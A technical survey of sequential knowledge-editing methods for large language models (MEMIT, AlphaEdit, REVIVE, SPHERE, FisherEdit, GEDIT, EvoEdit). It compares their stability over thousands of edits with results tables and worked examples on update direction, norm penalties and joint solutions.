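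The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 20,000 zsRE edits and 17,000 WikiBigEdit edits, made in batches of 100. The columns for unrelated questions give the share of correct answers.

| Method | zsRE, efficacy | zsRE, unrelated questions | WikiBigEdit, efficacy | WikiBigEdit, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 36.8% | 38.9% | 24.9% | 38.9% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
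| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 26.3% | 63.2% | 20.2% |
| RLEdit | 91.1% | 41.4% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 49.5% | 79.6% | 48.5% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 48.2% | 81.2% | 45.2% |

After editing with UltraEdit or StableEdit, the model answered more unrelated questions correctly than before, so the edits must have changed its other outputs. Perhaps the model learned from thousands of short factual answers to reply in the style the test requires. We can't conclude from these scores that the editors preserved the model's behaviour, because a gain from style could hide a loss of factual knowledge.

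The results also depend on how often the weights change. Making 20,000 edits in batches of 100 takes 200 updates. When *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* wrote 19,086 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B one at a time, UltraEdit's efficacy was 77.6% and RLEdit's was 81.6%. AlphaEdit's was 22.3%, compared with 86.1% in batches, although the two studies used different versions of the model. On CounterFact, which Ma, Chen and colleagues didn't test, UltraEdit's efficacy was 60.1% and RLEdit's was 65.4% after 20,877 single edits. Their paraphrase scores were 52.9% and 49.2%, close to chance. In the same test, AlphaEdit with a fixed target length had an efficacy of 98.0% and a paraphrase score of 82.7%.

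## The direction of a change against its size

Even with target values of a fixed length, MEMIT collapsed far sooner than AlphaEdit, partly because the two methods change the weights in different directions. Several research teams have concluded that the direction of a change matters more than its size.

The matrix diag(10, 0.1) multiplies the first entry of a key by 10 and the second by 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the first diagonal entry changes it by 1%, while adding 0.1 to the second doubles it. Both changes have a Frobenius norm of 0.1, so any limit on that norm allows both or neither. Similarly, in the second-order argument about fine-tuning, the loss rises faster along some directions than others.

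It is harder to say which directions are dangerous. The first direction produces most of this matrix's output, so a change there may damage something the model relies on. A change in the second direction is far larger relative to the original weight, but it can't affect ordinary text if ordinary keys have no second entry.

### Directions that preserved keys do not use

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed changing the weights only in directions that preserved keys do not use. These directions make up the null space of K₀, the matrix of preserved keys. To find them, the editor computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keeps those with an eigenvalue of zero. From these it builds a projection matrix P, which retains the part of a vector inside the null space and removes the rest. Since PK₀ = 0, replacing an update Δ with ΔP gives

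(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

This holds for any Δ, so in theory the size of the update makes no difference to the preserved keys.

Suppose keys have three entries, the value has one, and the third entry of every preserved key is zero. An edit has the key (2, 1, 0.5) and the residual 1. The minimum-norm update is about (0.38, 0.19, 0.10), with a norm of 0.44, and it shifts the value for the preserved key (3, 1, 0) by 1.33. The only update in the null space of the preserved keys that makes the edit is (0, 0, 2). It is more than four times as large but leaves the value for that key unchanged. The larger update is safer for every preserved key, but not for keys missing from the sample. For example, it would shift the value for the key (0, 0, 3) by 6, compared with 0.29 for the minimum-norm update.

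AlphaEdit therefore still limits size. With Kₚ for the keys of earlier edits, it minimizes

‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖².

The first term is the error on the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third is a norm penalty that Fang and colleagues added to keep the solution stable. In the example, this penalty reduces the update from (0, 0, 2) to (0, 0, 0.4), so the edit writes only 20% of the residual.

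Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% for efficacy, 94.2% for paraphrase and 67.9% for neighbourhood, compared with 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same scores for AlphaEdit and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Long runs also weakened the models' general abilities and their safety-related refusals. If the projection worked exactly as in theory, the preserved keys would have been as well protected after the last edit as after the first.

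### Why real null spaces are only approximate

ROME's formula uses C⁻¹, the inverse of the second-moment matrix of ordinary keys. An invertible matrix has no null space, so if the formula works with a given sample of text, the keys from that sample leave no direction entirely unused. Fang and colleagues describe K₀ as having 100,000 columns, and a key in LLaMA3-8B has 14,336 entries, so the sample is large enough for its keys to cover every direction.

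Fang and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, and they treat those up to 0.01 as zero. If the eigenvalue is the mean square of the keys' components in a direction, 0.01 corresponds to a typical component of 0.1. The update (0, 0, 2) would then shift the values for ordinary keys by about 0.2. Size therefore matters again when the null space is approximate, because doubling the update would double the shift.

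The cut-off also removes only a few dozen directions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit*, so it is unclear how much the projection contributes to AlphaEdit's success. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that an editor can only estimate the null space from a finite sample of keys. Text unlike the sample may use directions that the sample hardly uses.

*BetaEdit* calls the resulting disturbance of preserved knowledge "leakage". In LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout a sequence of CounterFact edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. This is probably because MEMIT penalizes changes in each direction according to how much ordinary keys use it, whereas AlphaEdit penalizes changes equally in all the directions it keeps, including those just below the cut-off.

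### Protecting the strongest directions of the weights

AlphaEdit finds its directions in a sample of keys, but an editor can also look for them in the original weights. Like PRUNE's updates, these weights split into components of different strengths. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* argues that a model's general abilities depend mainly on the strongest components.

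As a first test, the researchers rebuilt LLaMA3-8B's feed-forward matrices using only the strongest components, which together made up 5% of the sum of singular values. The model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on four GLUE tasks.

They then divided the components into ten groups, each with a tenth of the sum, and added random changes of equal Frobenius norm to the input directions of one group at a time. Changes to the two strongest groups caused sharp losses, while changes to the three weakest had little or no effect. This is direct evidence that changes of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. But the strongest groups contain fewer directions, so the same norm changes each direction more. Ordinary keys may also have larger projections onto those directions, in which case MEMIT's measure of disturbance would predict the same result.

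The third test followed 2,000 MEMIT edits made in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and general ability declined rapidly after round 10, and by round 20 the strongest singular directions were almost perpendicular to the original ones. However, the overall similarity of the strongest components to the originals fell sharply only after about round 15, later than the decline it is supposed to explain, so the distortion may be partly a result of that decline.

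The paper's method, REVIVE, takes an update from any editor and removes every part that involves a strong input or output direction. For the matrix diag(10, 0.1), with the first direction protected, an update with rows (3, 1) and (2, 1) becomes one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows scores in LLaMA3-8B after 10,000 edits in batches of 100. NSE is the method from *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*.

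| Method | Efficacy, CounterFact | Paraphrase score, CounterFact | Neighbourhood score, CounterFact | Efficacy, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 62.3% | 55.0% | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6% | 84.6% | 62.2% | 83.5% |
| RECT | 60.2% | 54.9% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| RECT with REVIVE | 92.7% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 84.2% |
| NSE | 77.6% | 44.4% | 86.1% | 45.6% |
| NSE with REVIVE | 98.9% | 92.3% | 65.7% | 94.4% |

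NSE lost 20 points on neighbouring facts, probably because many of its edits had previously failed and so had changed little. On GLUE, models edited with REVIVE kept 86% of their original performance on average. Without REVIVE, MEMIT and RECT fell almost to zero after 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit after 8,000. Over 20,000 CounterFact edits, REVIVE raised efficacy by 75% on average relative to the original methods. These edits came in batches of 100, so the weights changed only 200 times.

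REVIVE also slowed the growth of the edited matrix's norm, although it has no term that limits the norm. The table shows the Frobenius norm of this matrix in layer 3 of GPT-J.

| Edits | MEMIT | MEMIT with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.5 | 105.5 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 153.6 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 159.3 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 163.5 |

The norm of the weight matrix grew almost 200-fold with MEMIT and by 55% with REVIVE. Even with REVIVE, the total change may not have been small. If it was perpendicular to the original weights, its norm was about 125, larger than that of the original matrix.

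These results don't fully separate the effect of an update's direction from that of its size. Removing components from an update can only make it smaller, so REVIVE reduces both the size of each step and the movement in protected directions. The experiments don't include a control that shrinks MEMIT's updates to the same norms without changing their directions, nor do they compare REVIVE with a plain norm penalty. REVIVE with MEMIT scored higher on all three CounterFact measures than ENCORE did with the same number of edits and batch size. But MEMIT alone also had higher efficacy in the REVIVE experiments than in the ENCORE experiments, so part of the gap may come from the set-up.

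### The case that weak directions are fragile

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, locate the vulnerability in weak directions instead. They consider the hidden representations that a layer produces for many texts and find the directions in which these vary most and least. If an edit shifts the representation by c in some direction, and the typical size of the representation in that direction is s, the relative change is

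R = |c|/s.

A shift of 0.1 gives R = 0.01 where the usual signal is 10. Where the usual signal is 0.1, the same shift gives R = 1, which means the change is as large as the original signal.

In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction had a singular value of 194, and the weakest had a singular value of about 0.000003. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes in layer 30 were in weak directions. Even a single edit could give R above 1 in many directions. If successive edits change the weights in the same direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

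Part of this result follows from the definition, since dividing by a tiny number gives a large one. The smallest singular values may also be rounding error, because the largest in layer 5 is about 57 million times the smallest, a wider range than single-precision arithmetic can reliably resolve. In layers 5 to 25, the representations used most of the available directions, with an effective number that was 76% to 80% of the maximum, although Ren and colleagues describe them as collapsed, meaning that they use far fewer directions than are available. The effective number fell to 25% only in layer 31, well after the layers that editors usually change.

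The researchers say that a large R shows "relative fragility, not semantic importance", and that it need not change the model's behaviour. They compared the median R with editing scores over a sequence of edits. Its rank correlation with edit success was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. For AlphaEdit it was −0.20, which was not statistically significant. The p-values correspond to only nine measurements per method, and, as with norm growth, a correlation within a sequence of edits is weak evidence of a cause. The theory also assumes that the directions stay fixed, but the researchers found that the weak ones shift rapidly as edits accumulate.

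### Two different kinds of direction

REVIVE protects strong directions of the weights, while Ren and colleagues warn about weak directions of the representations. These directions may differ, because the representations also depend on the keys and include contributions from other layers.

In the example, if ordinary keys are equally large in both entries, the output of diag(10, 0.1) is 100 times stronger in the first direction than in the second, so the strong weight direction is also the strong representation direction. But if a key's typical entries are 0.01 and 100, the outputs are about 0.1 and 10, and the strong weight direction produces the weaker signal.

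The two claims are compatible even when the directions match. A change can double a very weak signal without harm if the later layers hardly use that signal, and a much smaller relative change in a strong signal can still alter the model's answers. But when the directions match, the two analyses would give an editor opposite reasons for concern, because REVIVE moves the whole change into the second direction, where R is largest.

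The evidence for protecting strong weight directions is better, because REVIVE changed different groups of directions and measured the loss of ability. Ren and colleagues measured only the relative size of the changes and how it correlated with editing scores. REVIVE's success over long sequences of edits also suggests that models tolerate large relative changes in weak weight directions, although the same may not hold for representations. A direct test would shift representations by equal amounts along strong and weak directions and compare the damage.

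### How evenly the weight vectors are spread

*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* measures how the rows of the edited matrix are arranged relative to each other. It scales each row to length one, which makes the rows points on a sphere, and computes their hyperspherical energy, a sum over pairs that increases as the points move closer together. If each pair contributes the inverse of its squared distance, two perpendicular rows contribute 0.5 and two rows 10° apart contribute about 33. Because every row is scaled to the same length, the energy depends only on the rows' directions, and multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change it.

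The researchers tracked the energy over 5,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA3-8B, in batches of 100, with six editing methods. Most methods collapsed well before 3,000 edits, and sharp changes in energy accompanied the drops in performance. AlphaEdit had the steadiest energy and lasted longest.

They also prove that a large change in energy implies a large disturbance to preserved outputs. The proof assumes that the changes are small and that the preserved keys are perpendicular to each other and have length one. For such keys, the disturbance equals the size of the weight change, so the theorem essentially shows that a large change in energy requires a large change in weights. It therefore gives no reason to care more about direction than size. A steady energy also does not guarantee that outputs are preserved, since rotating all the rows together would change the model's outputs but leave the energy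 the same.

Their method, SPHERE, finds the main input directions of the original weights and removes or weakens the part of each update that lies along them. Unlike REVIVE, it doesn't restrict output directions. The table compares AlphaEdit with and without SPHERE, counting only the model's top answer. LLaMA3-8B received 15,000 edits and Qwen2.5-7B received 5,000, both in batches of 100.

| Model and dataset | Efficacy, AlphaEdit | Efficacy, with SPHERE | Neighbourhood score, unedited | Neighbourhood score, AlphaEdit | Neighbourhood score, with SPHERE |
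|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, zsRE | 86.6% | 90.0% | 38.0% | 28.8% | 45.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B, CounterFact | 4.4% | 52.9% | 18.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 42.0% | 70.0% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 43.9% | 60.8% | 15.1% | 2.3% | 3.8% |

*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* reports that LLaMA3-8B kept its original scores on reasoning, inference and question-answering tasks after 15,000 edits with SPHERE. But on CounterFact, the number of neighbouring facts for which the model's top answer was right fell by more than two thirds.

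The experiments don't test a plain norm penalty as a separate method. AlphaEdit already contains one, so the table shows that adding SPHERE to a penalty of fixed strength improves results. A stronger penalty might have produced part of the gain, because SPHERE also makes updates smaller. SPHERE's benefit was much smaller in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, where it delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

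### Penalizing important weights more

Yang, Fu and colleagues weight the penalty on each individual weight by its importance. Their method, FisherEdit, minimizes

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²,

where Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to the weight in row i and column j. The researchers estimate it once, before editing, from 1,000 MMLU questions. If every Fᵢⱼ were 1, the last term would be a plain norm penalty.

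At a single token, the gradient for a weight is the product of the key's jth entry and the loss's sensitivity to the ith output, so the measure reflects both how strongly text activates an input and how much the corresponding output matters to later layers. MEMIT's disturbance term includes only the first factor. The importance values approximate the curvature of the loss, much like the Fisher limit that Zhu and colleagues tried on BERT. That limit gave no gain over a limit on the largest entry of the weight change.

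In this group, only the FisherEdit researchers directly compared their method with a plain norm penalty. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 975 CounterFact facts in batches of 100. The scores are based on comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers, and the last column is the mean of the other three.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
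| AlphaEdit, published strength | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% | 87.7 |
| AlphaEdit, best strength tested | 99.9% | 90.8% | 75.0% | 88.5 |
| Plain norm penalty | 99.9% | 91.0% | 72.2% | 87.7 |
| FisherEdit without its top 1% of importance values | 99.5% | 90.9% | 74.0% | 88.1 |
| FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% | 88.8 |

Weighting the penalty by importance raised the neighbourhood score by about 3.5 points over the plain penalty and made almost no difference to the other two scores. Nearly half of that gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the largest 1% of importance values with the median. Random values did worse than equal ones, so unequal penalties help only if they reflect real differences between weights.

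The gain is uncertain, partly because the researchers kept λ the same when they switched to the plain penalty, although the best λ may differ between the two penalties. At its best strength, AlphaEdit's average came within 0.3 points of FisherEdit's in this model, 1.9 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.0 in Olmo-3-7B. The order of the edits also mattered. Over three random orders in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FisherEdit's neighbourhood score was only 0.2 points higher than AlphaEdit's, while its paraphrase score was 2.5 points higher.

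The sequence was also very short, since editing 975 facts in batches of 100 changes the weights only ten times. FisherEdit preserved general language ability well over those ten changes, but they are too few to test whether importance weighting prevents the kind of collapse that appears after thousands. The importance values may also go out of date. When the researchers re-estimated them after the last edit, 72% to 75% of the weights originally in the most important tenth were still in that group.

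### Setting the penalty edit by edit

A penalty of fixed strength affects some edits much more than others, because an edit with editability e writes only the fraction e/(1 + e) of its residual. Liu and colleagues' method, GEDIT, sets the penalty's strength for each edit so that e is always the same.

Suppose kᵀC⁻¹k is 30,000 for one edit and 5,000 for another. With MEMIT's usual strength of 15,000, their editabilities are 2 and 0.33, so MEMIT writes 67% of the first residual and only 25% of the second. To write 67% of both, the editor has to lower the strength to 2,500 for the second edit. The lower strength makes that edit more likely to succeed but multiplies its squared disturbance by about seven. With GEDIT, hard edits therefore do more damage and easy ones do less.

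GEDIT also allows no change in the directions that ordinary keys use most. It penalizes changes in the remaining directions according to how much ordinary keys vary in them, whereas AlphaEdit assumes those directions are empty. The disturbance in the most heavily used directions was therefore zero, which may explain why GEDIT sometimes kept more unrelated facts intact than a history-aware version of MEMIT even when GEDIT's total disturbance was larger.

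Liu and colleagues tested 10,000 edits in three models, in batches of 1, 20 and 200 and in three different orders. They gave all the locate-then-edit methods the same protection for earlier edits. On CounterFact in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, with batches of 1 and therefore 10,000 separate changes to the weights, AlphaEdit and the history-aware MEMIT both scored zero on every measure. GEDIT scored 64.7% on paraphrases, close to its 67.8% with batches of 20. Making 10,000 changes is a much harder test than those of REVIVE, SPHERE and FisherEdit, which changed the weights between 10 and 200 times.

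Liu and colleagues tested GEDIT's two parts separately by adding each to other editors and again making 10,000 single CounterFact edits. In GPT-J, setting the strength for each edit raised the history-aware MEMIT's efficacy from 26.7% to 78.1%, and protecting the most-used directions raised it to 71.7%. Either part alone produced most of the improvement.

The experiments don't include a plain norm penalty such as ENCORE's, but AlphaEdit provides a partial comparison because it penalizes the norm of the projected update. Adjusting the strength of that penalty for each edit raised AlphaEdit's efficacy in GPT-J only from 83.7% to 84.1%, but in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct it delayed collapse from 2,000 edits to 5,000. Protecting the most-used directions did more, raising AlphaEdit's efficacy after 10,000 edits from zero to 77.8%. Efficacy also depends on which directions are protected. In GPT-J, GEDIT's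 efficacy was about ten points higher when the protected directions accounted for 90% of the variation in ordinary keys than when they accounted for 85% or 95%.

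## Remembering earlier edits, in the calculation or outside the weights

AlphaEdit, RLSEdit and GEDIT include the keys of earlier edits when they compute a new update. Two papers from 2026 argue that this record of past edits matters more for stability than limits on the size or direction of weight changes. But the papers seem to disagree about whether AlphaEdit already uses the record correctly.

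### How past keys enter the formula

To write one fact, MEMIT inverts the matrix λC + kkᵀ, which combines the ordinary keys with the new one. An editor that remembers its history adds every earlier key as well:

Aₜ = λC + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ

Δₜ = (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹.

Aₜ is large in the directions of earlier keys, so its inverse is small there and the update leaves those directions mostly unchanged. The editor only has to store the running sum, whose size doesn't depend on the number of edits.

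Now suppose an editor writes all t facts together, balancing their errors against the disturbance of ordinary outputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

WₜAₜ = λW₀C + v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ.

Subtracting the same equation for the first t − 1 facts leaves WₜAₜ − Wₜ₋₁Aₜ₋₁ = vₜkₜᵀ. Since Aₜ₋₁ = Aₜ − kₜkₜᵀ, this becomes

(Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁)Aₜ = (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ,

which is the sequential update above. Editing one fact at a time therefore gives exactly the same weights as solving for all the facts at once. This requires that the keys and target values don't change during the sequence and that the editor measures each residual on the current weights.

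For example, let λC be the identity matrix and let the original weights give 0 for every key. The first edit has the key (3, 0) and the target 1, and the second has the key (2, 2) and the target −1. The first update is (0.3, 0), which gives 0.9 for the first key. It also raises the value for the second key to 0.6, so the second residual is −1.6 when computed from the current weights but −1 when computed from the original ones.

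| How the editor computes the second update | Final weights | Value for first key (target 1) | Value for second key (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first key | (−0.06, −0.36) | −0.17 | −0.82 |
| Includes the first key, residual from current weights | (0.24, −0.59) | 0.72 | −0.70 |
| Includes the first key, residual from original weights | (0.26, −0.37) | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| Solves for both facts together | (0.24, −0.59) | 0.72 | −0.70 |

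Ignoring the first key erases the first edit. Including that key but measuring the residual on the original weights leaves most of the second edit unwritten. The joint solution keeps most of both edits, but its total drift is 0.64, compared with 0.36 when the editor ignores the first key.

### Projection without a memory of past edits

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, tested whether AlphaEdit is stable because of its projection, which removes the parts of an update that ordinary keys use. They used a task in which the model has to retain only the latest facts, so AlphaEdit's formula no longer includes earlier keys. If projection were enough, the model's general abilities should survive.

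Instead, Llama-3's text broke down into brackets and place names. Its score on SST, a sentiment test, fell from 0.83 to 0, and its MMLU score fell from 0.56 to 0.01. The researchers then restored the terms that AlphaEdit omits on the assumption that its projection is exact. With these terms, the model scored 0.85 on SST and 0.55 on MMLU. The projection is only approximate, so each update slightly disturbs the preserved outputs. The omitted terms contain the sum of these disturbances over all updates so far, and that sum can become large even when each disturbance is small.

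The restored terms concern the preserved keys, not the keys of past edits. One of them pulls the model's outputs for ordinary text back towards their original values, which can also erase earlier edits, since the task doesn't require the model to keep them. When Wang and colleagues tested a full solution to this task, efficacy was 100% on the latest facts but only 8.4% on the discarded ones, close to the unedited model's 7.9%. The experiment is good evidence that approximate projection can't protect a model by itself, but it doesn't show that a model can hold thousands of edits.

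In a second experiment, the researchers tested this directly by writing 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3 in batches of 100, with and without the keys of earlier batches. The scores compare the probabilities of the old and new answers. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, and it was 9.3 before editing.

| Method | Earlier keys | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score | Perplexity |
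|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | ignored | 57.4% | 54.8% | 47.9% | 54 million |
| MEMIT | included | 99.9% | 95.3% | 80.0% | 9.7 |
| AlphaEdit | ignored | 56.4% | 54.1% | 49.8% | 566,000 |
| AlphaEdit | included | 98.9% | 93.9% | 68.6% | 10.8 |

MEMIT has no projection or norm penalty, but once it included the keys from earlier edits, it avoided collapse and did better than AlphaEdit on neighbouring facts. This is strong evidence that remembering past edits matters more than AlphaEdit's projection.

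The benefit varied between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity was 9.2 before editing, 10.0 when MEMIT's calculation left out earlier batches and 9.4 when it included them. These sequences changed the weights only 20 times, and some models can evidently tolerate that many changes even when the calculation leaves out earlier edits.

### Adding trimming to a stable rule

Wang and colleagues also added RECT- and PRUNE-style trimming to the version of MEMIT that includes earlier keys. Trimming moves the weights away from the joint solution, so they recorded what it removed and included that in the next calculation to try to restore it. The table shows results for the same 2,000 edits to Llama-3.

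| Trimming | Correction | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not needed | 99.9% | 95.3% | 80.0% |
| PRUNE | no | 99.8% | 95.2% | 80.2% |
| PRUNE | yes | 99.9% | 94.9% | 79.9% |
| RECT | no | 97.0% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| RECT | yes | 99.9% | 94.3% | 81.6% |
| RECT, keeping 20% of entries | no | 60.1% | 41.7% | 88.6% |
| RECT, keeping 20% of entries | yes | 98.5% | 87.8% | 84.1% |

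PRUNE made almost no difference because the updates never became large enough to trigger it, so this test doesn't show whether its restraint would help or hurt a stable editor. RECT removed part of each update, which protected neighbouring facts but reduced performance on paraphrases. The correction recovered most of that loss by gradually writing back what RECT had removed.

These results support the researchers' conclusion that trimming is unnecessary for stability, although it may still help slightly. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3, the neighbourhood score was 64.8% with corrected RECT and 61.4% without trimming. Efficacy and paraphrase scores were almost the same in both cases.

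Wang and colleagues go further and state that equivalence to a well-defined joint solution guarantees stable edits. Their own long runs don't fully support this, since a joint solution can also damage a model if it has to fit enough facts. After 10,000 edits, Llama-3's MMLU score had fallen from 0.56 to 0.36, and its average over six general tasks from 0.63 to 0.56. Qwen2.5's average fell only from 0.67 to 0.65.

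### When facts change again, and when protection is absolute

A joint solution treats every stored fact as equally valid, which causes a problem when an edited fact changes again. The old and new versions have the same key but different targets, so the solution produces a value between them. If the targets are 1 and −1, that value is 0. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues subtract the old key and its target from the stored sums. This requires a separate record of any fact that may later need to be replaced, and the record grows with the number of edits.

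*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) protects earlier edits more strictly than AlphaEdit, which only penalizes changes to them. After each edit, EvoEdit removes the new key's direction from the directions that later updates can use. In theory, later edits then can't change the value for that key.

The researchers made 2,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, then rechecked the first 100. Accuracy on these facts fell by 53% for the original prompts and 34% for paraphrases with AlphaEdit, compared with 2% and 7% with EvoEdit. AlphaEdit's formula already includes keys from earlier edits, so including them doesn't ensure that old edits survive thousands of changes to the weights.

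But strict protection limits later edits. In its exact form, EvoEdit uses up one direction for every independent key, and Llama-3-8B has at most 14,336 directions available because each key has that many entries. EvoEdit also can't revise an edited fact, because a second edit with the same key has no open direction. Other facts about the same subject would be hard to write too, since their keys are nearly identical.

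EvoEdit's efficacy in Llama-3-8B was 98.3% across 10,000 edits made in batches of 100, with a paraphrase score of 91.2% and a neighbourhood score of 63.9%. These are close to the 98.5%, 91.1% and 61.4% that Wang and colleagues report for MEMIT with earlier keys and no strict protection.

### Three rates of weight growth

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives worst-case limits on the norm of the edited matrix for three kinds of editor. In the simplest case, a single weight starts at 0, every key is 1, the preserved keys contribute 1 to A, and every edit has a residual of 1.

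If the editor ignores earlier edits, each update adds 1/2. If the penalty includes earlier keys but each edit still targets a further shift of 1, update s adds 1/(s + 1). If the editor solves for all t edits together, measuring residuals on the original weight, the total is t/(t + 1).

| Edits | Earlier edits ignored | Earlier keys in the penalty only | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
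| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

The general limits follow the same pattern. Let r be the greatest length of a residual, c the greatest length of a key and μ the smallest eigenvalue of the preserved keys' contribution to A. Let α be the least that the edited keys add to A per edit in any direction, on average. Then the norm of the edited matrix after t edits exceeds the original norm by at most

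- rt/(2√μ) if the editor ignores earlier edits
- (rc/α)(1 + log t) if earlier keys only enter the penalty
- rc/α if the updates match the joint solution.

The logarithm appears because A grows with every edit. The limit on the size of the sth update is therefore about 1/s of the first limit, and over t edits these fractions add up to roughly log t. In the joint solution, the sum of the residuals and the matrix A both grow in proportion to t, so their ratio stays bounded.

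The last two limits require the edited keys to cover every input direction. After 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B they can't, because each key has 14,336 entries, so the theory can guide expectations for sequences of this length but doesn't guarantee these limits. Without this condition, the argument used for RLSEdit still gives a weaker limit, which is that the joint solution's drift can grow no faster than the square root of the number of edits.

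The experiments applied 10,000 edits one at a time. Editors that did not account for earlier edits typically failed within a few hundred edits, and those that only added earlier keys to the penalty often failed after several thousand. The joint version of MEMIT kept working through all 10,000. The table shows its results on CounterFact in Qwen3-8B, counting only the model's top answer.

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
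|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Paraphrase score | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Neighbourhood score | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Norm of edited matrix, layer 4 | 170 | 212 |
| Norm of edited matrix, layer 8 | 191 | 214 |

General ability hardly changed, although the layer 4 norm was still rising by about 3 with every thousand edits at the end. The weights may also have changed a lot. If the change in layer 4 between the two checkpoints was perpendicular to the weights at the first checkpoint, its size was about 127, well over half the final norm.

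In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the joint version still had an efficacy of 96.4% and a paraphrase score of 69.7% after 6,000 single CounterFact edits. Of the six other editors, only HSE hadn't fallen to zero by then, and it scored 64.6% and 42.5%.

A fast version of the method updates both the inverse of A and the weights recursively, so small rounding errors accumulate despite the mathematical equivalence. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, its efficacy was 81.2%, compared with 91.3% when the editor recomputed the weights from the original matrix and the stored sums. The fast version took 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, while ordinary MEMIT took 16.

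### Does AlphaEdit already match the joint solution?

Wang and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's updates add up to a joint solution. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* instead groups AlphaEdit with editors that use earlier keys only in the penalty and derives a separate joint version.

In all three formulas, the update is a vector multiplied by kₜᵀPAₜ⁻¹, where P is AlphaEdit's projection and A now includes P too. The formulas differ only in how that vector is written.

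| Formula | Vector |
|---|---|
| AlphaEdit in Wang and colleagues | vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ |
| AlphaEdit in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* | rₜ |
| Joint version in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* | rₜ − (Wₜ₋₁ − W₀)kₜ |

In the joint version, rₜ is the residual on the original weights, vₜ − W₀kₜ. Substituting this into the last row gives vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ, the same vector as in the first row. So with fixed targets and equal penalty strengths, the supposedly new joint version is the same as the AlphaEdit rule in Wang and colleagues.

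The middle row depends on whether rₜ is computed from the original weights or the current ones. With the original weights, the rule doesn't account for shifts caused by earlier edits, as in the third row of the two-edit example. With the current weights, rₜ equals vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ, and all three rules agree for a given set of targets. The second reading fits the experiments better, because the paper attributes the explosive weight growth in these runs to residuals that lengthen as the edited weights grow.

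This leaves the targets themselves. In the standard search, as *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* describes it, the editor adds a shift d to the current value Wₜ₋₁kₜ. The target's distance from the original value is then

vₜ − W₀kₜ = d + (Wₜ₋₁ − W₀)kₜ.

The second term is drift from earlier edits, which is now part of the new target. AlphaEdit still solves a joint problem exactly, but the problem's targets can move farther away as the weights change. The limit on weight growth then no longer applies unless something else keeps the targets bounded. If the editor computes every key and target from the original model, as *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* does in its main experiments, earlier drift can't enter the targets. The two papers' claims are compatible because one concerns the joint solution for whatever targets the editor used, and the other concerns targets computed before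 any editing.

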